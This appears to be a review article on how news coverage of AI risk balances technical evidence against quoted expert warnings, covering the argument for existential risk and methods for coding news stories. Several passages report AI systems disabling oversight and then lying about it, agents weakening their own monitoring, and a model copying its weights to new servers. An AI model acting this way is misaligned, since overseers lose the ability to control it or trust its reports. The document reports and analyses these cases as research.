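# Technical evidence and quoted expert warnings in news coverage of AI risk

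## What a news story about AI risk can report

News stories about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) report test results, what AI systems did inside company networks, what insiders saw, and what well-known researchers fear. The dangers range from faulty medical software to human extinction, for which journalists have no past case to cite.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that people on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" mainly for extinction.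 A headline about "catastrophic risk" may therefore refer to human extinction or to a much smaller harm.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Developers and outside testers run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. A developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, abilities and known problems.

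A news story can also report p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. These estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

### The usual argument and the evidence for each step

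Some people worry mainly about misuse, such as a small group making a pathogen with an AI model's help. The more prominent fear is that the systems themselves slip out of human control. Carlsmith breaks that argument into six premises and other writers cut it differently, but it comes down to roughly this:

1. Companies build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that beat people at tasks which bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.
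2. Developers struggle to specify what they want from such a system, and to check what it has learned to aim at.
3. Many different aims give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it achieve whatever it is aiming at.
4. Human oversight fails, because people notice too late or cannot stop the system.
5. The harm is irreversible.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps, and some steps have much more of it than others.

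A news story can report measured trends for the first step. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its researchers time people on software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that time horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

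Outsiders have checked this trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested the effect of errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias, that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, remains unchecked for lack of data.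 A journalist can therefore report "this ability doubles every so many months" with more confidence than "this model can do a job of so many hours". Neither statement is enough to settle step one, though, because the data end with today's models and any extension of the trend is a forecast.

Experiments provide evidence about the second step. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more by circling, crashing and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) classes this as specification gaming, where a system meets the literal goal it was given but not the intended one. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, including some from systems in real use. For example, a healthcare screening program that predicted patients'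 costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because hospitals had spent less on them. She found weaker evidence for goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one afterwards. The standard example is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

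Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems are sometimes misaligned, but people disagree about how severely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system which placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, yet nobody would fear it. The argument from instrumental convergence requires misalignment so severe that the system would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals. Thorstad doubts that language models tend that way. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does. Hadshar is similarly cautious about models that say they would seek power, since they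 may only be echoing their training text.

The third step, known as instrumental convergence, rests mostly on theory, and researchers have proved versions of it. Alexander Turner and colleagues, for example, showed in a simplified mathematical model of decision-making that for most goals the best policy keeps a range of options available. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that it follows that many AI systems will seek power, or that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the claim about permanent disempowerment supports the conclusion, and it is the hardest to show. In 2023 Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power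 in the real world, but laboratory results have appeared since. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A staged opportunity like this is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would tend to do in ordinary use.

On the fourth step, the evidence now includes incidents as well as experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight in the laboratory and then made false statements about it. They also report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result less informative. Outside the laboratory, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) relayed the company's account that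 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) weakened internal safety monitoring while working, and that one of them then denied it. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI also flagged two other incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

People who accept the argument will see these cases as failures of oversight. Sceptics will reply that somebody did find out, and that people will have further chances to step in before anything irreversible happens. The incidents fit both readings, so a journalist has good reason to report details such as how long the failure lasted and who caught it.

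Nobody can test the fifth step by experiment, so the evidence for it is mostly forecasts. Carlsmith sees a very big difference between AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and AI systems disempowering more or less everyone. He put the probability of the first leading to the second at 40%. Bengio and colleagues judge that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would scale up to a loss of control. The fifth step also raises a question of values, because a few philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe.

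### Three kinds of statement

A news story about AI risk can include technical content, first-hand reports and expert judgement, which differ in what a reader can do with them. Technical content reports a measurement, an experiment, the details of an incident, how a system works or a step of an argument, so that a reader can weigh it. A first-hand report is a source's account of what they saw or did. Expert judgement is a specialist's opinion or forecast about something not yet observed.

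Take one danger, an AI agent that switches off the software watching it. Here are three invented sentences about it:

- **Technical content:** "In 31 of 200 test runs the agent turned off the program that logged its actions, nearly always when the logging slowed it down."
- **First-hand report:** "I was on the team that read those logs, and we had two days to do it before the release."
- **Expert judgement:** "Within five years these agents will get around any monitoring we know how to build."

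The first sentence gives a rate and a circumstance, and another laboratory could try to repeat the test. The second contains no measurement, but it is still evidence that only an insider can supply, and a reporter could look for a colleague or an email to confirm it. The third may be right, and it may come from the person best placed to know, but unless the speaker also gives reasons, readers can weigh it only by deciding how far to trust the speaker. Including those reasons would also give readers some of the technical content. Without them, the sentence is a quoted warning, meaning a statement of danger whose only support in the story is the speaker's standing.

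All three sentences could appear in a story as quotations from the same person, so counting quotations is a poor way to measure how much evidence a story contains. An engineer can explain an experiment in a quotation, and a reporter can write two paragraphs of alarm without attributing it to anyone. One short post can also mix expert judgement with first-hand reporting. When a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The probability is expert judgement, while the remark about the plan is closer to a first-hand report because it concerns his own work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying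 AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) printed both and stated that such probabilities "are not measurements".

Technical content can still be wrong, since researchers can design a test badly. Expert judgement still has value, although an insider may have a grievance or shares in the company. For the fifth step of the argument, informed judgement may be the best anyone has.

### What a conclusion and a name leave out

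Carlsmith's report shows how much can sit behind a single figure. He gave each of his six premises a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The first was that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 (65%), and the second that there are strong incentives to build them (80%). The third was that aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%). Next came misaligned systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%), this growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone (40%), and that outcome counting as an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together:

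0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about 5%. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and a year later raised the total to more than 10%.

If one person doubles only the third figure, to 80%, and another doubles only the fifth, both get about 10%. The first thinks developers will probably find alignment very hard, but that the world will more likely than not contain the damage. The second is more hopeful about alignment but expects a serious failure, if one comes, to end with humanity permanently losing power. They would want different research and probably different laws, but a story that printed only their p(doom) would make them appear to agree. P(doom) figures can also refer to different events. Hubinger's "over 10%" was about everyone dying within a decade, while Carlsmith's was about humanity permanently losing power by 2070.

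Field's survey also found that people who work on AI agreed more about whether to be concerned than about the steps in the argument. He emailed 1,090 of them and 111 answered, so the percentages describe a small group of volunteers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and 35% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. Safety researchers' agreement with that last statement averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale, and academics' averaged 2.93. The answers tended to cluster into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

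"Most experts say we should be concerned" would be a fair summary of that survey, but it would leave out the disagreement over the off switch. A reader who has only the conclusion and a name cannot tell which step of the argument is in dispute, or whether next month's experiment or incident is a reason to worry more or less. How much news coverage of AI risk gives readers material they can weigh, and how much gives them only a warning and the standing of the person who made it? Does the difference change what readers believe?

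## How to measure the technical content of a news story

A single article proves little about AI coverage in general, so researchers use content analysis, which means sorting the content of many texts into defined categories and counting what falls into each. They have to choose outlets and dates, filter out irrelevant articles, decide what to count, write rules for sorting it, and check that different people who follow the rules get the same answer. Any of these choices can change the result, sometimes from "most articles" to "few articles".

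### Choosing the stories

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) wanted to study the coverage that most people see. They took a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, which left 18, including the BBC, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. This excluded The New York Times, the main source for several of the largest earlier studies. Either choice is defensible, but findings about free sites may not hold for a paper with specialist AI reporters.

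They collected articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to compare the two periods. Slater, Scholfield and Moore (2021), in *Reporting on Science as an Ongoing Process (or Not)*, had no such event on which to base a comparison. They drew three years between 2010 and 2018 at random, then four months within each, and looked for science news in three American newspapers. The choice of dates matters a great deal when sampling coverage of AI risk. Someone who sampled only the second week of September 2026 would find many statements by Anthropic employees, because one of them had just resigned. A week in which a company disclosed a failure would probably yield more about what AI systems had done.

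Filtering can remove most of the articles a search returns. Ryazanov and colleagues found 15,539 articles. They removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 that mentioned AI only outside the text of the article, for example in the page's code. That left 6,055, or 39%. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India, of which they kept 8,924.

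Removing duplicates affects what the study measures. If forty sites carry the same agency story about a warning, counting it once describes what journalists wrote, while counting it forty times comes closer to what readers saw.

The choice of search words can also bias the result. A search for "extinction" or "existential risk" will mostly find articles that quote warnings, since a report about an agent that switched off its monitoring may use neither term. It is safer to search broadly for AI and then have people pick out the articles that mention a danger.

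### Choosing what to count

The simplest unit of analysis is the whole article. A coder, who classifies the articles, notes whether a feature appears anywhere in each one. This is quick, but one sentence about sample size counts as much as ten paragraphs about an experiment.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, and his colleagues counted paragraphs instead. Editors of New Jersey's 26 daily newspapers chose what they considered their best stories on environmental risk from 1984, and the team analysed all 248 articles, which contained 6,486 paragraphs. Sandman reported the main results in a booklet for the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986), a year before the full study appeared. Only 32% of the paragraphs dealt with risk. Nearly half of those were about whether a hazardous substance was present, such as dioxin in a landfill, which left 17%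 of all paragraphs on how dangerous anything was. Most of the risk paragraphs were opinion, asserting or denying the risk without documentation. Since editors had picked these stories as their best, ordinary coverage probably did worse.

The booklet also shows how easily a percentage can mislead when the group it refers to is unclear. It classifies 58% of "risk paragraphs" as calling something risky, 18% as calling it not risky and 24% as mixed or intermediate, and gives the mixed paragraphs as 4.2% of all paragraphs. But 24% of the 32% would be nearly 8% of all paragraphs, so "risk paragraphs" must here mean the smaller group, the 17% that dealt with how dangerous something was. Applying the 58% to the wrong group would give about 1,200 alarming paragraphs instead of about 640.

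The result also depends on what a coder leaves out. According to the EPA booklet, a presidential commission analysed the first week of coverage of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and found that 60% of the clearly alarming or clearly reassuring passages were reassuring. The figure rose to 73% when the count excluded complaints about the flow of information and local people's general expressions of fear. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes coverage of the technical issues.

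A paragraph of AI news can easily contain both a test result and somebody's fear, so it is too large a unit for separating them. A statement, meaning a single claim that a reader could accept while rejecting the next one, works better, but coders first have to agree on where each statement begins and ends. Sentences avoid that problem, and a program can find them. Ryazanov and colleagues identified 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI explicitly. As they acknowledge, this misses sentences that refer to AI only as "it", which may include some of the most frightening sentences in a story.

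### How much detail counts as evidence

Studies of science news have counted missing technical information for decades. Pellechia's *Presenting science news* compared science coverage in The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and The Washington Post over three decades. Her 1997 article gives the periods as 1966–70, 1976–80 and 1986–90. Science took up a growing share of the articles, but the accounts did not become much more comprehensive and "frequently omitted methodological and contextual information".

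More precise figures come from a 1990 study by Singer, which found that 60% of accounts omitted qualifying statements, 48% did not discuss the method, 45% changed the emphasis and 36% overstated how widely the results applied. Pellechia repeats these figures in her article's introduction, but they are Singer's, as Kua, Reder and Grossel make clear in *Science in the news* (2004). To find errors like these, a coder has to compare the news story with the original research, because the story alone won't show which qualifications are missing.

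Some more recent counts look better. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* (2015) examined 130 items from Google's health news that reported on tests of treatments and other interventions. Three quarters gave the study's design and 68% its sample size, but only 44% mentioned any limitation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Science Media Monitor* looked at 281 newspaper articles about 165 widely covered studies from 2015 to 2017, and found that 75% described the process that led to the finding. Yet Slater and colleagues concluded that attention to methods was comparatively rare in 163 articles from roughly the same decade, most of them from two of the same newspapers.

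Most of the conflict probably comes from differing definitions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counted any mention of the number of participants, the length of a study or the name of a tool as process. Slater and colleagues required more than an incidental indication of method, and reserved "process" for articles that also discussed matters such as peer review, replication or disputes between laboratories. The samples also differed, since Annenberg's articles all reported particular studies, while Slater's search for "science" or "scientists" also brought in opinion pieces and obituaries.

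The same article can count as technical under one rule and not under another. Kua and colleagues followed a discovery about how cancer spreads from the journal paper through a press release to two newspaper stories, and concluded that the newspapers had left out the reasoning, context and methods. But the USA Today story counts as describing the process under Annenberg's rule, because its opening mentioned the glass slides carrying 10,000 known genes that the researchers had used as detectors.

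For AI risk, a sensible threshold is to count a detail only if it would help a reader judge the claim. "The model did it in 3 of 50 tests, after researchers told it to succeed at any cost" meets that threshold, while "Researchers tested the model" does not. The instruction to succeed at any cost matters as much as the test result, but a story that omitted it could still score very high on a count of technical details. Finding such an omission requires comparing the story with the original report, as Kua and colleagues did.

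### A coding scheme with two questions

A coding scheme is a set of written rules that coders use to assign text to categories. For AI risk, coders can start by picking out risk statements, which assert, deny or estimate a danger from AI, or describe how well anyone is controlling it. They then identify who makes each statement and what supports it.

The answer to the first question is the statement's source, which in journalism means a person, organisation or document to which a story attributes information. Useful groups are AI companies and their staff, former staff, outside researchers, officials, campaigners, and the journalist where there is no attribution. The second question has five possible answers:

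| Support in the story | What the coder looks for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A measurement, an experiment, details of an incident, or how a system works | Technical content |
| Reasoning | A step of an argument that a reader can examine | Technical content |
| Witness | What the speaker saw or did | First-hand report |
| Standing | Only who the speaker is | Quoted warning, or quoted reassurance if it plays the danger down |
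| None | No support and no named speaker | Bare assertion |

Two shares then summarise a story:

Technical share = risk statements with technical content ÷ all risk statements

Quoted-warning share = quoted warnings ÷ all risk statements

The shares of technical evidence and quoted expert warnings need not add up to 100%, because the total also includes first-hand reports, reassurances and bare assertions. Reassurances need their own category because otherwise a story quoting a chief executive's unsupported promise that everything was safe would look better than one quoting an unsupported warning.

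A few rules settle most unclear cases. Support counts only if it appears in the story itself, since many readers won't follow a link. A number given without reasons, such as "a 20% chance of catastrophe", is coded as a quoted warning, not as evidence. If a statement has more than one kind of support, the coder records the one nearest the top of the table. If the journalist repeats a claim, the coder counts it once.

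Researchers who combine stories also have to say how they combined them. Suppose one story has 20 risk statements, 10 of them technical, and another has two, neither technical. Pooling the statements gives a technical share of 45% (10 of 22), while averaging the two stories' shares gives 25%. The pooled figure describes all the printed statements and the average describes a typical story. Long articles can make the two differ widely.

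### The scheme applied to a real story and an invented one

These two applications illustrate the method. They are not a sample, and nothing follows from them about AI coverage in general.

The Next Web reported on 9 September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had resigned, and that Evan Hubinger had agreed with him in public. From the opening of the story through its comments on Hubinger's reply, there are ten separate risk statements:

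| Statement | Who says it | Support | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Coxon | Standing | Quoted warning |
| They are racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" | Coxon | Standing | Quoted warning |
| Their safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it | Coxon | Standing | Quoted warning |
| Researchers there see the hazards but continue, believing a competitor would move faster if they stopped | Coxon | Witness | First-hand report |
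| AI could kill all humans | Hubinger | Standing | Quoted warning |
| The chance is above 10% within a decade | Hubinger | Standing | Quoted warning |
| Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence | Hubinger | Witness | First-hand report |
| It is not clearly on track to solve it | Hubinger | Witness | First-hand report |
| Everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real | Journalist | None | Bare assertion |
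| Nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would hand the lead to whoever worries least | Journalist | Reasoning | Technical content |

The quoted-warning share is 50%, the first-hand-report share is 30%, and the technical share is 10%. The only technical content is a step in an argument about competition; there is no measurement, experiment or incident. The table leaves out Coxon's age and career. It also leaves out his view that private companies should not make this decision alone, because that is a claim about who ought to decide.

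Several of these codes are debatable. Coxon's remark about inadequate safety work might be a first-hand report, since he had worked at both companies, but the story includes nothing he saw that would support it. Coding the last statement as a claim about people's beliefs would reduce the technical share to zero. If Coxon's explanation of why researchers continue were counted as reasoning instead, the technical share would rise to 20%. With only ten statements, each change moves a share by ten percentage points.

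The journalist also repeats Hubinger's claims in less exact words. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. The journalist writes that the company "is not on a path to finding" a plan, which is a stronger claim because it omits "clearly". Counting repeated claims once keeps them from inflating the shares, but it also hides such changes, so a careful study would record them separately.

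A quoted-warning share of 50% doesn't make this a bad story, since its subject is what two insiders said. The story also gets no credit for its caveat about Hubinger's probability, because the scheme covers only risk statements and the caveat is about how to read one.

A report on an incident can look quite different. Here is an invented one:

> According to the company's log, a coding agent deleted 40 customer databases on Monday. Engineers had allowed it to clear out old files, and it treated any database without a recent login as old. A routine check caught the deletions after 52 minutes. Staff recovered all but three of the databases. "I was watching it happen and couldn't stop it from my desk," one engineer said. The chief executive said it could never happen again. A computer scientist at a nearby university said that far worse was certain within a year.

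If the quotation counts as a risk statement, each sentence contains one, for a total of seven. The first four give details of the incident, so the technical share is 57%. The other three are the engineer's first-hand report, the chief executive's quoted reassurance and the computer scientist's quoted warning, each 14% of the total.

The source also matters. The technical details here appear to come from the company responsible for the failure, and readers may wonder what it left out of its log. ABC News' story about OpenAI's agents also relied on OpenAI's own account. A high technical share therefore gives readers information to weigh, but that information may still be one side's version of events.

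### Whether another coder would agree

Two coders can agree often by luck, especially if they put most statements in the same category. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort statements into technical and non-technical and agree on 85% of them. Each calls about 72% of the statements non-technical. If they had assigned these labels at random, both would choose "non-technical" for about 52% of statements (0.72 × 0.72) and "technical" for about 8% (0.28 × 0.28), so chance agreement is about 60%. Then:

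kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The coders' kappa was 0.625, which means they achieved 62.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The same 85% agreement is much less impressive if each coder calls 90% of statements non-technical, because chance agreement is then 82% and kappa falls to about 0.17. This matters for AI risk coverage because technical statements may be rare. Two coders could agree on nearly all statements while disagreeing about most of the ones the study is meant to count.

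A second coder of The Next Web's story might accept eight of the ten codes above, but call the remark about inadequate safety work a first-hand report and the point about competition a bare assertion. Observed agreement would then be 80%, chance agreement 34%, and kappa about 0.70. Many researchers would accept that kappa, but there is no statement that both coders call technical, so a study should report agreement for each category as well as overall.

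Coders need training to agree on how to classify articles. The Annenberg Public Policy Center trained five coders on 58 articles over six rounds. By the end, nine of its 11 items scored above 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two coders. The coders agreed perfectly on whether an article mentioned a finding, which almost every article did. Agreement was only 0.73 on whether it described the process behind the finding and 0.71 on whether it mentioned disagreement among scientists. Those two items are the closest to what a study of AI risk would need.

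Slater and colleagues tested agreement on 30 shared articles and got an alpha of 0.63 for the main focus of an article. They could easily recognise stories that reported only outcomes, but had trouble deciding when a story said enough about method or process. They then stopped calculating agreement and had a second coder check every article, with all three discussing the doubtful ones. That may well produce better decisions, but it doesn't measure how reliably another team could repeat them. Even high agreement doesn't show that the coding is right, because two coders with the same bad rule will agree on the wrong answer. For example, if the rules counted every percentage as a measurement, both coders would mark Hubinger's 10% as technical content.

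### Letting a program do the coding

People can code a few hundred articles this way, but not tens of thousands. One compromise is to have software find the relevant sentences and people read a sample of them. Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", it marks a warning, with "artists" as the speaker. These labels come close to identifying who makes a claim, but they don't show what supports it. For questions of that kind, the researchers drew samples of 200 sentences on a topic, such as AI as a source of danger, and two people annotated them independently.

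Language models can assess whole articles. Piper and Pearman used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which of their 48,201 articles were really about AI. They tested four methods, including counting mentions of AI and checking the first five sentences, against 100 articles that people had labelled. The best method, with a weighted F1 score of 0.85, asked the model for an article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them.

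F1 combines two figures. Precision is the proportion of the selected articles that belonged in the selection, and recall is the proportion of the articles that belonged which the filter managed to select:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with 80% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of about 0.85. Reversing the figures gives the same score, but the filter then lets in fewer irrelevant articles and misses more relevant ones. The weighted version calculates F1 separately for articles about AI and for the rest, then averages the two scores, weighted by the number of articles in each group. A score of 0.85 is decent, but 100 articles is a small test. If the score were a simple percentage, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven points, and choosing the best of four methods on the same articles slightly inflates its score.

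The kind of article the filter misses matters more than the number it misses. A long story about a company's finances might include four paragraphs on a dangerous failure of its AI model, but AI safety might not be among the story's top three topics. If such stories tend to contain more technical detail than stories about warnings, the filter will make the coverage look less technical than it is.

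Piper and Pearman then asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each article and two or three keywords summarizing it. They wrote eight versions of the prompt and picked one at random for each article, so that no single wording could determine the results. To check the keywords, pairs of people rated their relevance for 100 articles without knowing which model had produced them. At least 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's were moderately relevant or better.

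But the overlap between the two models' rankings of the most common keywords was only 0.32 for the top 10 and 0.40 for the top 100 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call low to moderate agreement. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, if one model prefers "caution" where the other prefers "prudence". The disagreement also shows that the relevance test was lenient, since many different keywords can suit the same article. A rater may approve a model's answer that people would not have chosen themselves. For the coding scheme above, people should therefore code the statements without seeing the model's answers, then calculate kappa between their codes and the model's.

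Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do considerably better, but their labels still need checking because even modest errors distort the measured share of technical statements. Suppose a model recognises 80% of technical statements but also mislabels 10% of the others as technical. If the true technical share is 10%, the measured share will be 17%, with eight points from correctly recognised statements and nine from false alarms. If the true share is 50%, the measured share will be 45%. A real difference of 40 points between two newspapers would therefore be measured as 28.

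Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first newspaper, that gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works only if the error rates are similar in both newspapers, and they may not be. A model that misclassifies probabilities as measurements would produce more false positives in a paper that often prints p(doom) figures, so the hand-coded articles should come from every outlet in the comparison.

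## What content analyses of AI coverage have found

Researchers have run content analyses of AI news for years, mostly to measure its topics (such as business or healthcare), frames (the angle a story takes, such as economic opportunity or danger) or tone (how favourable a story is). The results help us judge two common complaints about AI journalism, that it hypes the technology and that it spreads alarm. We can learn much less from them about how often journalists support a claim of danger with evidence.

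### Before ChatGPT

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) comes closest to measuring the depth of coverage. It sampled 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, most of them in The New York Times. Benefits appeared in 53% of articles and risks in 48%. When an article mentioned a risk or benefit, coders used a three-point scale to rate how specifically the article discussed it.

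Journalists were most specific about misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings, all of which scored higher for specificity than any benefit. They were relatively vague about threats to human existence, AI running out of control and unforeseeable risks. This fits the complaint that stories about extinction give readers little evidence to weigh, but doesn't establish it, because a specific claim can still be unsupported. A prediction that AI will wipe out humanity in 2035 with an engineered virus is very specific but may have no evidence behind it. The sample was also small, since threats from AI were the main topic of only 34 articles. The researchers report only an average for how well their coders agreed, and specificity is probably harder to agree on than topic.

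Chuan and colleagues also concluded that most articles did not discuss any particular ethical issue in depth. Journalists tended to raise only a general worry in the headline, introduction or last paragraph. This seems inconsistent with the high specificity score for ethical problems, unless all the scores were low and ethics was just less vague than the rest. Leila Ouchchy, Allen Coin and Veljko Dubljević seem to have reached a similar view in *AI in the headlines* (2020). Piper and Pearman cite it among several studies in which journalists treated ethical questions more as practical or procedural matters than as moral debates.

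Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied 3,098 articles published in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. They used software to sort the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and a list of key phrases to identify four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. About 55% of the articles mentioned at least one of these risks, and the tone grew more critical over the decade. The list had no category for extinction or loss of control, so the study would not have detected any rise in coverage of existential risk.

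Among articles on AI and government, 69% mentioned biased data and 60% mentioned surveillance, compared with 11% and 12% of articles on the development of the technology itself. The stories most likely to explain how an AI system works were therefore among the least likely to mention these dangers. Nguyen and Hekman did not measure how much detail the stories that mentioned them gave, noting only that it ranged from a passing reference to AI to in-depth reporting.

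The last of these pre-ChatGPT samples was also the most closely analysed. In *Disappointment or hype?* by Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), three coders classified 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it usually criticised the idea as unrealistic.

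Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%, which sounds like a mildly favourable press. But the Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and the three newspapers were far apart:

| Newspaper | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 29% | 50% |

If each newspaper counts equally, benefits lead by only 42% to 40%, so most of the nine-point lead came from the Journal publishing more. Someone who read only the Post and someone who read only the Journal could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the press favored AI.

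### After ChatGPT

Coverage then grew about sixfold by Ryazanov and colleagues' counts, from 132 articles per month before ChatGPT's launch to 842 per month after it, though they give a tenfold increase in their summary. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so even sixfold could be somewhat too high.

The researchers used software to label sentences about AI, then picked out the labels related to danger, such as attacks, threats and warnings. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the launch. More frequent mentions of AI could account for this rise, because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8, and each extra mention gave an article another chance to receive a danger label. As a rough estimate, if every mention had kept the same chance of receiving such a label, the extra mentions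 alone would have raised the share to about 47%, more than the actual 44.8%.

The share of danger labels among all labels is a better guide because longer articles don't inflate it. It rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter, which someone who read only AI stories might not have noticed. But the number of AI articles with a danger label rose from about 300 to more than 2,200, so someone who read the news in general would have noticed a large increase.

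The software's "warning" label grew fastest, from 37 uses before the launch to 845 after it, and its share of the total tripled. Almost all of these uses came from a form of the verb "to warn". This is about as close as anyone has come to counting warnings in AI news, but 37 is a small base. The label also shows only that somebody warned, and a sentence that begins "Researchers warned" may still describe their experiment.

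Two people annotated sentences that had been labelled as danger. One annotator found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as more convincing email fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

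Surprisingly little of this coverage mentioned superhuman machines by name. Artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, came up in about 1.9% of articles both before and after the launch. Some of the unspecified threats may have been about extinction, but the counts don't show whether they were. The data end on 31 May 2023, so they also don't show whether the change lasted.

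### How much of the coverage concerns existential risk

The most direct figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected 42,853 English-language articles from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to list the harms from AI that each one reported. It found harms in 16,312 articles. The model then sorted the harms into categories, and an article could fall into several:

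| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
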